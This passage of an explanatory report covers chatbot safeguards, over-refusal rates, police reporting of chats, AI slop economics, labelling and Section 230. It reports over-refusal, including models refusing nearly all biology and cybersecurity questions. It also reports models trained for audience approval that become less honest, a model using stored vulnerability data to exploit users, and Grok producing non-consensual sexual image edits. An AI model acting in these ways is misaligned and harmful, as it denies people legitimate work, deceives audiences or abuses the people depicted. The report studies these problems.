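| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

In all four models, the app's system prompt reduced unsafe answers and increased false refusals. For Fable 5.1, it prevented about 4.9 unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests and caused 0.34 false refusals per 100 acceptable ones. If less than about 6.5% of sensitive requests are harmful, the false refusals it causes outnumber the unsafe answers it prevents. The prompt may still be worthwhile, because an unsafe answer can do far more damage than a false refusal.

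Some of the "unsafe" ratings are debatable. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to give the dose of a drug but explained how to inject it more safely. Anthropic counted this as a failure because its grading is deliberately strict, though it notes that many such replies discouraged drug use. Someone who works with drug users might call the same reply good harm reduction. A measured error rate therefore depends partly on what the company counts as unsafe.

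The languages were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The overall rates combine all seven, which could hide a weakness in one of them. If each language supplied a seventh of the harmful requests and all of Fable 5.1's unsafe answers in the app were in one language, its rate would be 3.3% instead of 0.47%. All seven have tens of millions of speakers or more, so the results can't show whether safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data. This gap matters because Facebook's worst failure was in Burmese, one of its less well-supported languages.

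False refusals also vary by subject. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 declined 2.1% of requests in a test of political even-handedness, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5.

All of these tests leave out the extra classifiers that Anthropic runs in its products, and those classifiers can cause many more refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, covers tests of Fable 5 that outside companies ran in June 2026. Artificial Analysis found that the system switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, compared with one in 10,000 acceptable requests in Anthropic's test.

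Anthropic retrained the biology classifier that summer. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company wrote more detailed guidance on harmless uses, asked experts for comments and checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, although work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained off limits. If the new classifier catches nearly as many harmful requests as the old one did, most of the original blocks had stopped acceptable work.

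In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistakes. Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless requests to leave a margin of safety, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic also offers a version with looser safeguards to organisations that pass its checks. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for its newest models. Knowing who is asking can reduce both kinds of error, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question, but the researcher has to give up some anonymity.

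A stricter filter causes more false refusals if nothing else changes, but a more capable model can sometimes reduce both false refusals and harmful answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental warnings. OpenAI built its main safety tests around real conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use, and they also can't be compared with Anthropic's.

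Some new rules will restrict acceptable requests no matter how good the model is. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even when the information is available elsewhere online. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that this applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so it also affects historians and journalists. OpenAI has evidently decided that some false refusals are worth accepting here.

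### Reading intimate conversations

A company has to examine what people say about their marriages, illnesses and debts to find harm that builds up slowly. Chatbot users state such things outright, whereas social platforms mostly infer them from behaviour, and Belli (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that this makes the privacy risks greater. OpenAI now shows adverts to some ChatGPT users, and Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, asks what adverts a chatbot will show to someone who has just revealed a secret.

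A company also has to keep conversations if it wants to check them later. The blogger Zvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that people who wanted to use Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

AI companies report some private conversations to the police. In 2025 OpenAI confirmed that its systems pass possible threats of violence to human reviewers, who can alert the police if they think the danger is immediate. OpenAI said it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly one for every six million of the 1.2 billion people who use its products each week. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic voluntarily reported Claude conversations to the police. In one, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa points out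 that Anthropic had published no threshold for reporting users.

Governments can also ask for conversations. OpenAI's policy is to hand over user data only in response to a valid legal demand, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). So even if a company never contacts the police itself, they may still obtain the conversations it stores.

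The case for scanning is strongest when someone threatens another person. The company may be the only one who knows about the threat, and the possible victim never agreed to the risk. In many places, a therapist who heard the same threat would be allowed or required to warn somebody. Scanning can also help users who would never complain, such as someone whose chatbot has been encouraging a delusion, because the company wouldn't otherwise know about them.

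Reviewing private chats for signs of danger may mean that strangers read many innocent conversations for each dangerous one. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient and can ask questions, a reviewer has only a transcript. A mistaken police visit could frighten or injure someone who was only venting. People who fear being reported may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which then couldn't direct them to help. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* reports that OpenAI's confirmation rattled users who had thought their chats were private, and that critics warned the policy could backfire.

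OpenAI accepted part of this argument in its 2025 policy. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions" (quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*).

Which side is right about threats depends largely on how often the referrals are justified. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many of the 200 involved a real danger, or how many innocent conversations reviewers read to find them. The policy would be much easier to defend if it had stopped several attacks than if it had mostly sent officers to the homes of people who had been joking.

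The case for human review is weaker for slow harm. The police cannot help a woman who is drifting away from her sister, and a chatbot could answer her more carefully without anyone reading her messages. But the software would still have to store a judgement that she was vulnerable. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model used this kind of information to select which users to exploit. A company that stores it would need to restrict it to safety systems and keep it from the systems that train for approval or choose adverts.

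Companies can measure harm with less intrusion than preventing it would require. For one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had a language model grade real conversations and combined the results to protect users' privacy. The same approach could estimate how many people a chatbot flatters into bad decisions. It could also compare two versions of the model, which is often enough for developers to correct a fault. It could not help any particular person, because that requires knowing who they are.

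### What outsiders can check

Companies decide what goes into their own transparency reports. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The company made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but has so far given no baseline, so readers can't tell whether that number is high or low (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The planned report would be more useful if it also gave the number of conversations people reviewed, the share of flags they upheld and the number of successful appeals.

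System cards are more detailed, but they mostly describe how a model behaves in tests before its release. Anthropic also hires outside testers, who examine versions of the model with and without its safety training. Such testing is a good way to find out what a model will do when provoked, but it can't show what the model has told a lonely user over six months of conversation.

Independent researchers have even less data. They can study a social platform's algorithm from outside by looking at public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chat. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from large social platforms, and Belli worked on its rules for access. Where access is voluntary, companies can withdraw it. Belli recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free academic access to its data in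 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

Researchers without access to private chats can pose as users or ask people to donate their chat logs. De Freitas and colleagues posed as users to test how companion apps respond to a goodbye. This worked well because the behaviour appears within a few messages, but it would work less well for behaviour that develops over months. Donated logs, like those that Moore and colleagues studied, contain long, real conversations. But because people choose whether to donate, researchers can use the logs to establish that a failure happens, but not how common it is.

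Embedded assessors, who work inside a company with some of an employee's access, could see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced this kind of access for six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

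Assessors can have access to a company without having access to its users' conversations. METR's published reviews of Anthropic that autumn covered the pace of AI research and the risk of catastrophic misalignment, not flattery or emotional dependence. Giving assessors intimate chats would also let more strangers read them. For many questions, assessors could use combined results and internal experiments instead.

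Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that such assessors could ask, including whether companies audit conversations about self-harm and delusions, how they track complaints about flattery, and whether longer memory makes replies more extreme. Another is whether a company has run A/B tests of sycophantic and less sycophantic versions to see which keeps more users or sells more subscriptions. An assessor could answer this question from the test results without reading any conversations, provided the company had agreed to include it in the assessor's scope.

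## Generated posts competing for attention in public feeds

Public posts are easier to check than private chats, but generative tools let people publish thousands of them with little effort and wait for a few to succeed.

### Why volume pays

Suppose a man generates short videos for 10 cents each. One in a thousand is a hit and earns him $400 in advertising money, and the rest earn nothing. These figures are invented to illustrate the economics. The expected payout is 40 cents per video, so his average profit is 30 cents. If he posts 5,000 videos a month, he spends $500 and can expect five hits, for a profit of about $1,500.

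Posting more also makes his income steadier. He would have a 99% chance of earning nothing if he posted ten videos, but less than a 1% chance if he posted 5,000.

He would lose money if he paid someone $5 to check each video for mistakes. Even if this doubled the chance of a hit, the expected payout per video would rise to only 80 cents, while the cost would rise to $5.10. Someone who put $50 of work into each video would need one in eight to be a hit to break even.

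People who make AI slop don't need to know in advance what viewers like. They can post thousands of videos and see which ones do best in the feed. Chai's chatbot made a similar selection on a smaller scale, using a reward model to pick the best of four replies.

Some channels appear to earn a lot this way. In October 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing examined the top 100 YouTube channels in every country. Of these 15,000 channels, 278 contained only slop, according to *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, a news report on the study. Together the 278 channels had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each on average. The highest estimate in Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, $4.25 million a year, is for an Indian channel with more than 500 videos about a realistic monkey in human situations. Many of the videos repeat the same set-up.

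These estimates multiply views by an average rate, which comes to roughly $2 per thousand views for the monkey channel. Outsiders can't tell whether the channels earn that much, or whether they are paid at all. The study covered only top channels, so it leaves out people who posted thousands of videos without a hit.

Even much smaller sums could attract people in countries with low wages. According to The Decoder's summary of his reporting, the journalist Max Read found that most slop producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Brazil, where they could earn more from YouTube than the median wage.

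### How much of a feed is slop

Kapwing created new accounts on YouTube and TikTok and classified the first 500 short videos that each received. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* also includes a count of videos under popular tags.

| Sample | What Kapwing counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New YouTube account, October 2025 | AI-generated videos | 21% |
| New YouTube account, October 2025 | "Brainrot": compulsive, nonsensical videos, often AI-generated | 33% |
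| New TikTok account, May 2026 | AI slop | 59% |
| TikTok videos under children's tags, May 2026 | AI slop | 57% |

Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality content generated automatically to collect views or sway political opinion, but its TikTok study counted every video with obviously AI-generated visuals, plus low-quality compilations with AI-generated scripts and voices. A carefully researched history film with obviously generated pictures would therefore count as slop, while a careless video with convincing visuals might not. The 59% figure is better evidence of how much obviously generated video a new user might see than of how much of that video is careless.

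The comparison between the platforms is also weak because it relies on one account on each, seven months apart. Kapwing sells video tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias the count.

A high share of slop doesn't prove that the ranking algorithm favours it, because slop might make up most of what people upload. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google could settle this for YouTube. The company would have to compare slop's share of uploads with its share of views.

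The share of slop varies greatly by subject. On TikTok it made up about a third of videos on science and education, health, and history, but less than 2% of those on fitness, music and fashion. Under the tag #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were slop. One video for preschool children used Sesame Street characters to teach counting, but the numbers didn't match the cookies on screen. Small children may not notice such mistakes and can't complain about them, which makes them an easy audience for these videos.

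Researchers have also measured generated text, mostly with software that tries to detect it. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates that roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora, and over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles, were generated. The Wikipedia figure is more sensitive to detection errors. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of human-written articles, more than a third of the flagged articles would be false alarms.

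### When creators invest in both quality and clickbait

Many people compete for attention without making slop. A news publisher, for example, can spend money on better reporting, write more sensational headlines, or do both. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out what creators will choose when a platform ranks by engagement.

In a simple version of the model, each creator makes one item, with an amount x of quality and an amount g of tricks such as clickbait:

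Engagement = x + g

Cost to the creator = x + γg

Value to the user = x − g/t + α

Here γ is the effort that tricks take relative to quality, and lies between 0 and 1 because tricks take less. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the value of an item that took no effort. The platform excludes items whose value to the user is below zero, since the user wouldn't view them, and recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement. The creator of the recommended item wins a prize worth 1.

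Adding tricks is an easier way to raise engagement than improving quality, so a creator adds them until the user is about to lose interest. The creator then has to improve the quality before adding more. The highest-quality items therefore tend to contain the most tricks, such as a well-reported article with a sensational headline.

Surprisingly, making tricks more expensive can lower the quality of what people view. Suppose there are two creators, α is 0 and t is 1, so each unit of quality lets a creator add one unit of tricks. If tricks are free, a creator who spends 0.6 gets 0.6 units of quality. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the same money buys only 0.4 units of each. The average quality of the winning item here is 2/(3 + 3γ), where γ is the cost of tricks relative to quality.

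| Cost of tricks relative to quality (γ) | Average quality of what users view |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |

This is a poor argument for making clickbait easier, because making it harder reduces the use of tricks as well as the quality. The value to the user is zero in all three rows. If α is above zero, so that even items made with no effort are worth something, making tricks harder can leave users better off despite the lower quality.

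Immorlica and colleagues also show that users can do worse under engagement ranking than under random recommendations. With random recommendations, creators have no reason to put effort into tricks or quality, and the user gets a value of α from every item. With engagement ranking, creators add tricks until some or all of that value is gone. Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result for moreish content, where the longest sessions left users with no value.

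The evidence from real posts is weak. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter survey data, angrier tweets tended to have more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Immorlica and colleagues treat anger as a trick and likes as a sign of quality. But anger may attract likes, which would produce the same correlation even if angrier tweets were no better.

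The model also fits slop less well than it fits newspapers, because it assumes that each creator makes one item and that users can judge its quality before viewing it. But the man with 5,000 videos needs only a few to succeed, and viewers may not find out that a video is careless until their view has been counted.

### Training models to win an audience

People can also train a language model on an audience's choices to make it better at winning attention. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this makes a model less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

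The models competed in three simulated markets. They wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who read two versions of each text and picked the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning versions. The other, which worked better on average, also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

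Another model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new texts in each market for several faults. The table shows the results for the method that used the audience's comments.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
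| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The paper's best-known result is that Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Over the same training, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57. The two rates started far apart and ended close together, so Qwen's large percentage rise is weak evidence that competition makes models produce more disinformation on social media.

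Some of the errors were small. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post gave the number as 80. In another, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. These errors are still serious because a reader would have no reason to doubt them.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by only 77.4% with the same training method, less than before, and fell with the simpler method. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that training for an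 audience encourages exaggeration and populist rhetoric is therefore stronger than the evidence about disinformation.

El and Zou also compared the trained models only with the originals, not with copies trained on randomly chosen texts. Further training might make a small model less accurate whatever the audience prefers. This may have happened with Qwen's sales pitches, where misrepresentation rose by about 40% even though the trained model won only 50.5% of contests against the original.

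The strongest evidence that the training works outside a simulation is a test of Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the win rate in the simulation. This shows that a model can learn to persuade real people by training on a simulated audience. The result is not evidence that people preferred the false pitches to the true ones, and there was no similar test for social media posts.

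AI companies can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election data for safety reasons but had no comparable restriction on sales or social media data. However, anyone can train an open model on their own computers, where the model's developer can't check the data.

### Asking a model for a popular answer

Without this kind of training, language models seem poor at predicting what people will reward. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked each answer by votes against other answers to the same question, so that a popular question didn't make all its answers look good. They then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement.

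The models' answers contained more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations when written for higher engagement. Among the real answers, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes, while emotion and memorable phrasing were more strongly associated with higher vote counts. Zhang and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on the models' answers and used it to rank the real ones. It picked the most popular of four answers 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

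Votes are an imperfect guide to whether readers want careful reasoning, because early answers and well-known authors may get more votes whatever they write. When 100 people compared the models' answers with real ones, they chose the model's answer as the one they would like or endorse in 60.4% of cases, though they nearly always thought the real answer looked more human. People who read two answers carefully for a study may reward reasoning that they would scroll past in their own feeds.

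The study also raises a doubt about *Moloch's Bargain*, which used a language model as its audience. Three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges ranked the real answers no better than chance. A model trained on a simulated audience may therefore learn to produce what another model rates highly. El and Zou's sales test partly addresses this doubt, but only for sales.

For slop makers, a model's poor judgement matters little. They can ask for a hundred versions and let the feed choose.

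### Feeds made entirely of generated video

In autumn 2025 two companies opened feeds that contained only generated video. Meta launched Vibes in September and said its feed would become more personalised over time. Users could share the videos to Instagram and Facebook, so the videos could reach those feeds even if few people watched Vibes directly.

OpenAI released its Sora app on 30 September. Fortune (2025) reported concerns at the time that a flood of AI-generated videos would crowd out human creativity. Sam Altman shared some of these concerns, and the technologist Chris Messina quotes his warning that people could end up "sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning). Altman wanted Sora to optimise for long-term satisfaction instead, so that most users, looking back over six months, would feel that it had made their lives better.

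OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) set out more specific goals in February. The ranking was meant to favour creativity and participation over passive scrolling. Users could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for, and parents could turn off personalisation for teenagers and limit continuous scrolling.

OpenAI's Sora app was popular at first. It topped Apple's US chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). But downloads fell by 32% in December, a month when most apps do well, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Ubergizmo (2026) cites estimates of 3.3 million downloads in November and 1.1 million in February. It also reports that, despite OpenAI's restrictions, the app quickly filled with deepfakes of celebrities, politicians and historical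 figures. A deepfake is a realistic generated or altered image, video or recording that people could mistake for a real one.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close its Sora app, which AP (2026) says alarmed Hollywood. The company also dropped plans for video generation inside ChatGPT and ended a $1 billion deal with Disney, according to *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026).

Sora's failure is weak evidence of whether its ranking goals were good. Falling downloads show that fewer new people were trying the app, which could happen as the novelty wore off, whatever the ranking goals were. The announcement came less than six months after the launch, so no user could yet have applied Altman's test. A feed that discourages passive scrolling may lose users to one that encourages it, but testing that would require two versions of the same app.

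### Payments and spam detection

Large platforms can discourage slop most directly by no longer paying for it. In the example of the man with 5,000 videos, removing half of them before they earned anything would cut his expected payout to 20 cents per video, still twice the cost. The platform would have to remove more than three-quarters of them to make him lose money. It could also make him lose money by refusing to pay his account, which wouldn't require finding every video.

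YouTube's rules deny advertising money to mass-produced and repetitive videos. In January 2026, YouTube went further and closed 16 channels under this policy, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. The channels had 35 million subscribers and nearly 5 billion views, about 8% of the views on the slop channels that Kapwing counted.

Critics said the crackdown also hit legitimate creators who don't appear on camera. Such mistakes are predictable, because a classifier may flag a language teacher's videos as repetitive if every lesson uses the same template. Creators who are wrongly flagged can lose their income, so such rules need a good appeals process.

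Slop creators who lose platform payments may also have other sources of income. One of the biggest slop channels in Kapwing's study, a South Korean channel about cute pets defeating wild animals, appeared to link to an online shop that pays for referrals. Someone who posts slop to influence an election may not need the platform's money. Platforms also don't always withhold payments. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found that they were helping to fund accounts that repeatedly posted misleading content.

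*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that platforms generally apply the same rules, detection methods and penalties to generated posts as to any others. One existing detection method, matching new uploads against a bank of known images, should work less well against slop because a generator can make every copy slightly different.

Account behaviour is harder to disguise. Posting 5,000 videos a month is suspicious because few people could film that many. Under the counting video with the Sesame Street characters, Kapwing found many comments of random letters, which help make a video look popular. A platform can act on these signals without deciding whether anyone used AI.

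### Labels and provenance marks

Platforms can also tell viewers which posts are generated. Many AI tools add provenance marks, which record where a file came from. These can be notes in the file's metadata, signed records in a shared industry format called C2PA, or invisible watermarks in the image itself, such as Google's SynthID. A platform can look for these marks and add a visible label, and creators can label their own posts. The European Union now requires some of this marking.

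*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the labels work. In September 2026 the researchers made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools, posted them on four platforms, and checked for labels a day later. They could detect provenance marks in all but two of the files with free tools.

| Platform | Uploads the platform labelled | Existing AI labels visible without opening the description |
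|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% |

The last column comes from a separate collection of 10,722 public posts. Instagram labelled the most uploads but hid the largest share of its labels, so a user scrolling through videos might see no more labels there than on TikTok.

Overall, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). They did better than in a test by the publication Indicator earlier in 2026, in which Instagram labelled only 14%, though the tests used different tools. The remaining failures should be fairly easy to fix, since most of the files carried marks that anyone could have found.

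Generated files are harder to label once they have circulated. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find. Someone who saves a generated video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore pass on a file with no readable mark, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

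This may explain why labelling was less reliable for real posts. The researchers searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of the posts they found. They judged 43 of these to be deepfakes, using a broad definition based on EU guidance that includes realistic scenes of people who don't exist. Only 14 of the 43 had a label. With so few cases, the true labelling rate for such searches could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post only if they saw clear signs of generation or manipulation.

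The deepfakes in the study that showed a view count, labelled or not, had a median of 160,000 views. Some showed invented war footage, and others hid a generated scene in a compilation of real ones.

Even correct labels have mixed effects. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels helped people recognise generated content but didn't remove the influence of a misleading video. Labels can also make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI, and trust misleading posts that have no label. If platforms label only a third of deepfakes, the other two-thirds may look more genuine.

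Creators also have a reason to avoid labels, because studies have found that labelled posts can get less engagement. A platform that relies on creators to label their own work can therefore penalise those who do. About 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok came from creators.

### When one company owns the generator and the feed

Labels could not have prevented the image abuse on X in January 2026. Users had begun asking Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into X, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or almost naked. Some of the photographs showed children. Grok posted the results as public replies, often under the original photograph, where the woman and her followers could see them.

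xAI owned both Grok and X. It could see the request, the photograph, the edited image and the audience, and it could have stopped the abuse at any of these points. The simplest would have been for Grok to refuse, because an image that doesn't exist needs no detection or removal.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's public image tool to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, and those who did were easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could still use the tool for abuse. The following week, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

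Owning both the image generator and the feed made the problem easier for X to fix, but it also removed a check on the generator. If an outside tool had made the images, X could have blocked them without harming a product of its own. When the platform owns the generator, each image also brings replies and views to the feed, and restricting the tool may reduce engagement with both products.

In the upload test eight months later, X correctly labelled both files that Grok had made. But labelling a sexual image as AI-made does very little to help the woman in it, because she is humiliated even if every viewer knows the image is fake.

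### Whether origin is the right thing to police

The Grok images were harmful because the people in them hadn't agreed to appear that way. A rule about consent would cover both these images and fakes made by hand in an image editor. YouTube has come closer to this approach by developing tools that let some people find videos showing their faces, but the tools cover only AI-generated likenesses.

Whether a post is AI-generated is an even poorer guide to its quality. At least 61 of the 165 brainrot videos on Kapwing's new YouTube account were not AI-generated, so banning every generated video would have left them in the feed and removed any good generated videos. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, has argued that being 75% AI-generated rather than 5% does not make a video better or worse.

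Science Feedback found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the misleading posts it identified on TikTok, 19% on YouTube and 7% on Facebook. A rule against generated content would therefore have missed most of the misleading posts on each platform.

Whether a post was generated matters more when its value depends on its being real. A generated video of a bombing is misleading as news footage even if a real bombing happened in the same town that day. Viewers also can't reliably tell for themselves whether a post was generated. In the labelling study, three researchers with substantial experience of generated content needed a lot of time to classify some posts, and five posts that they had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI turned out to have AI labels.

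Origin also matters because generators let people post far more. A person who writes misleading posts by hand may manage ten a day, while someone with a generator can make thousands. A platform can address this by limiting volume and payment for everyone. Such limits would also restrict a company that hired hundreds of people to copy videos, without affecting an artist who spends a month on one generated film.

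Labels could still give people more control over what they see. In 2025, TikTok introduced a setting that lets users ask for more or less AI-generated content. People who enjoy the monkey videos can keep watching them, and TikTok does not have to decide for everyone whether such videos are good. But the setting only works on videos that TikTok recognises as generated, and in the upload test TikTok failed to label seven of 17 videos.

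## Who is legally responsible for generated content

In the United States, a platform that leaves an unlabelled deepfake in its feed will rarely have to pay the people the deepfake harms, mainly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996.

### What Section 230 protects

In 1991 a court refused to hold the online service CompuServe responsible for a defamatory newsletter, because CompuServe hadn't reviewed it. Four years later another court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate.

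Congress removed that reason with two protections. First, the law doesn't treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. If someone posts a defamatory claim on Facebook, the victim can sue the writer but not Meta, as the magazine Reason explains. Second, the law protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. So Meta could remove too many posts in 2024 and leave more harmful ones up in 2025 without much fear of lawsuits.

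Most courts have also applied Section 230 to ranking. The law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes a 2019 ruling that Section 230 covered the Facebook algorithms that suggested Hamas content to users. In 2024, a different appeals court ruled that the law did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but decided the case without answering it.

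### Whether a chatbot's reply is the company's own

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for content that someone else provided. When ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement, no user had written the accusation. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, says it does not protect ChatGPT, according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during the *Gonzalez* hearing that generated text would fall outside the law, GZERO Media reports. Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* quotes a 2023 hearing at which a senator reminded Sam Altman that he had agreed with this view on a podcast.

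One argument against holding companies responsible is that a chatbot writes only what a user's prompt leads it to write. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) discusses another argument, that a chatbot merely remixes what other people have published. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025), expects courts to extend companies' legal protection as far as they can, because some have already excused companies whose algorithms treat all content alike.

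The argument about prompts is reasonable when a user asks for a lie about a colleague, but much weaker when the chatbot produces one without being asked. The statute also treats as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, so a user's part in creating a reply doesn't remove the company's responsibility for its own part. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in Reason that if the company were immune and the user hadn't written the lie, the victim might have nobody to sue.

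Two rulings from 24 March 2026 come closest to addressing who is legally responsible for generated content. The same federal judge in California decided both cases, which concerned fraudulent Facebook adverts for Chinese penny stocks. Goldman (2026) compares them in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images. The judge let the case continue because words the tool added were "still the creation of Meta" even if scammers had inspired them. He cited an earlier case in which redesigning an advert to increase engagement was enough to put Section 230 protection in doubt. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, and the judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

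So Section 230 protected the same company, with the same kind of scam, for ranking but not for writing. This is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, though, and other courts don't have to follow it. The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway in June, because federal securities law bars state-law suits like theirs. A company that loses Section 230 protection can still use the ordinary legal defences. Walters also lost his case against OpenAI in 2025, although OpenAI had not relied on Section 230.

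Companies may be deliberately avoiding the question of whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* argues that they benefit from leaving it open, because a court that rejected a Section 230 defence might also rule that chatbot output isn't speech, and they would then lose their free-speech defence too. Miller (2026) writes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* that a suit by three Tennessee teenagers against xAI, over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs, could force an answer.

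### Suing over the design

A plaintiff can try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a product works rather than what people said on it. A woman known in court as K.G.M., who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, did this in Los Angeles. Her lawyers compared infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters to a "digital casino".

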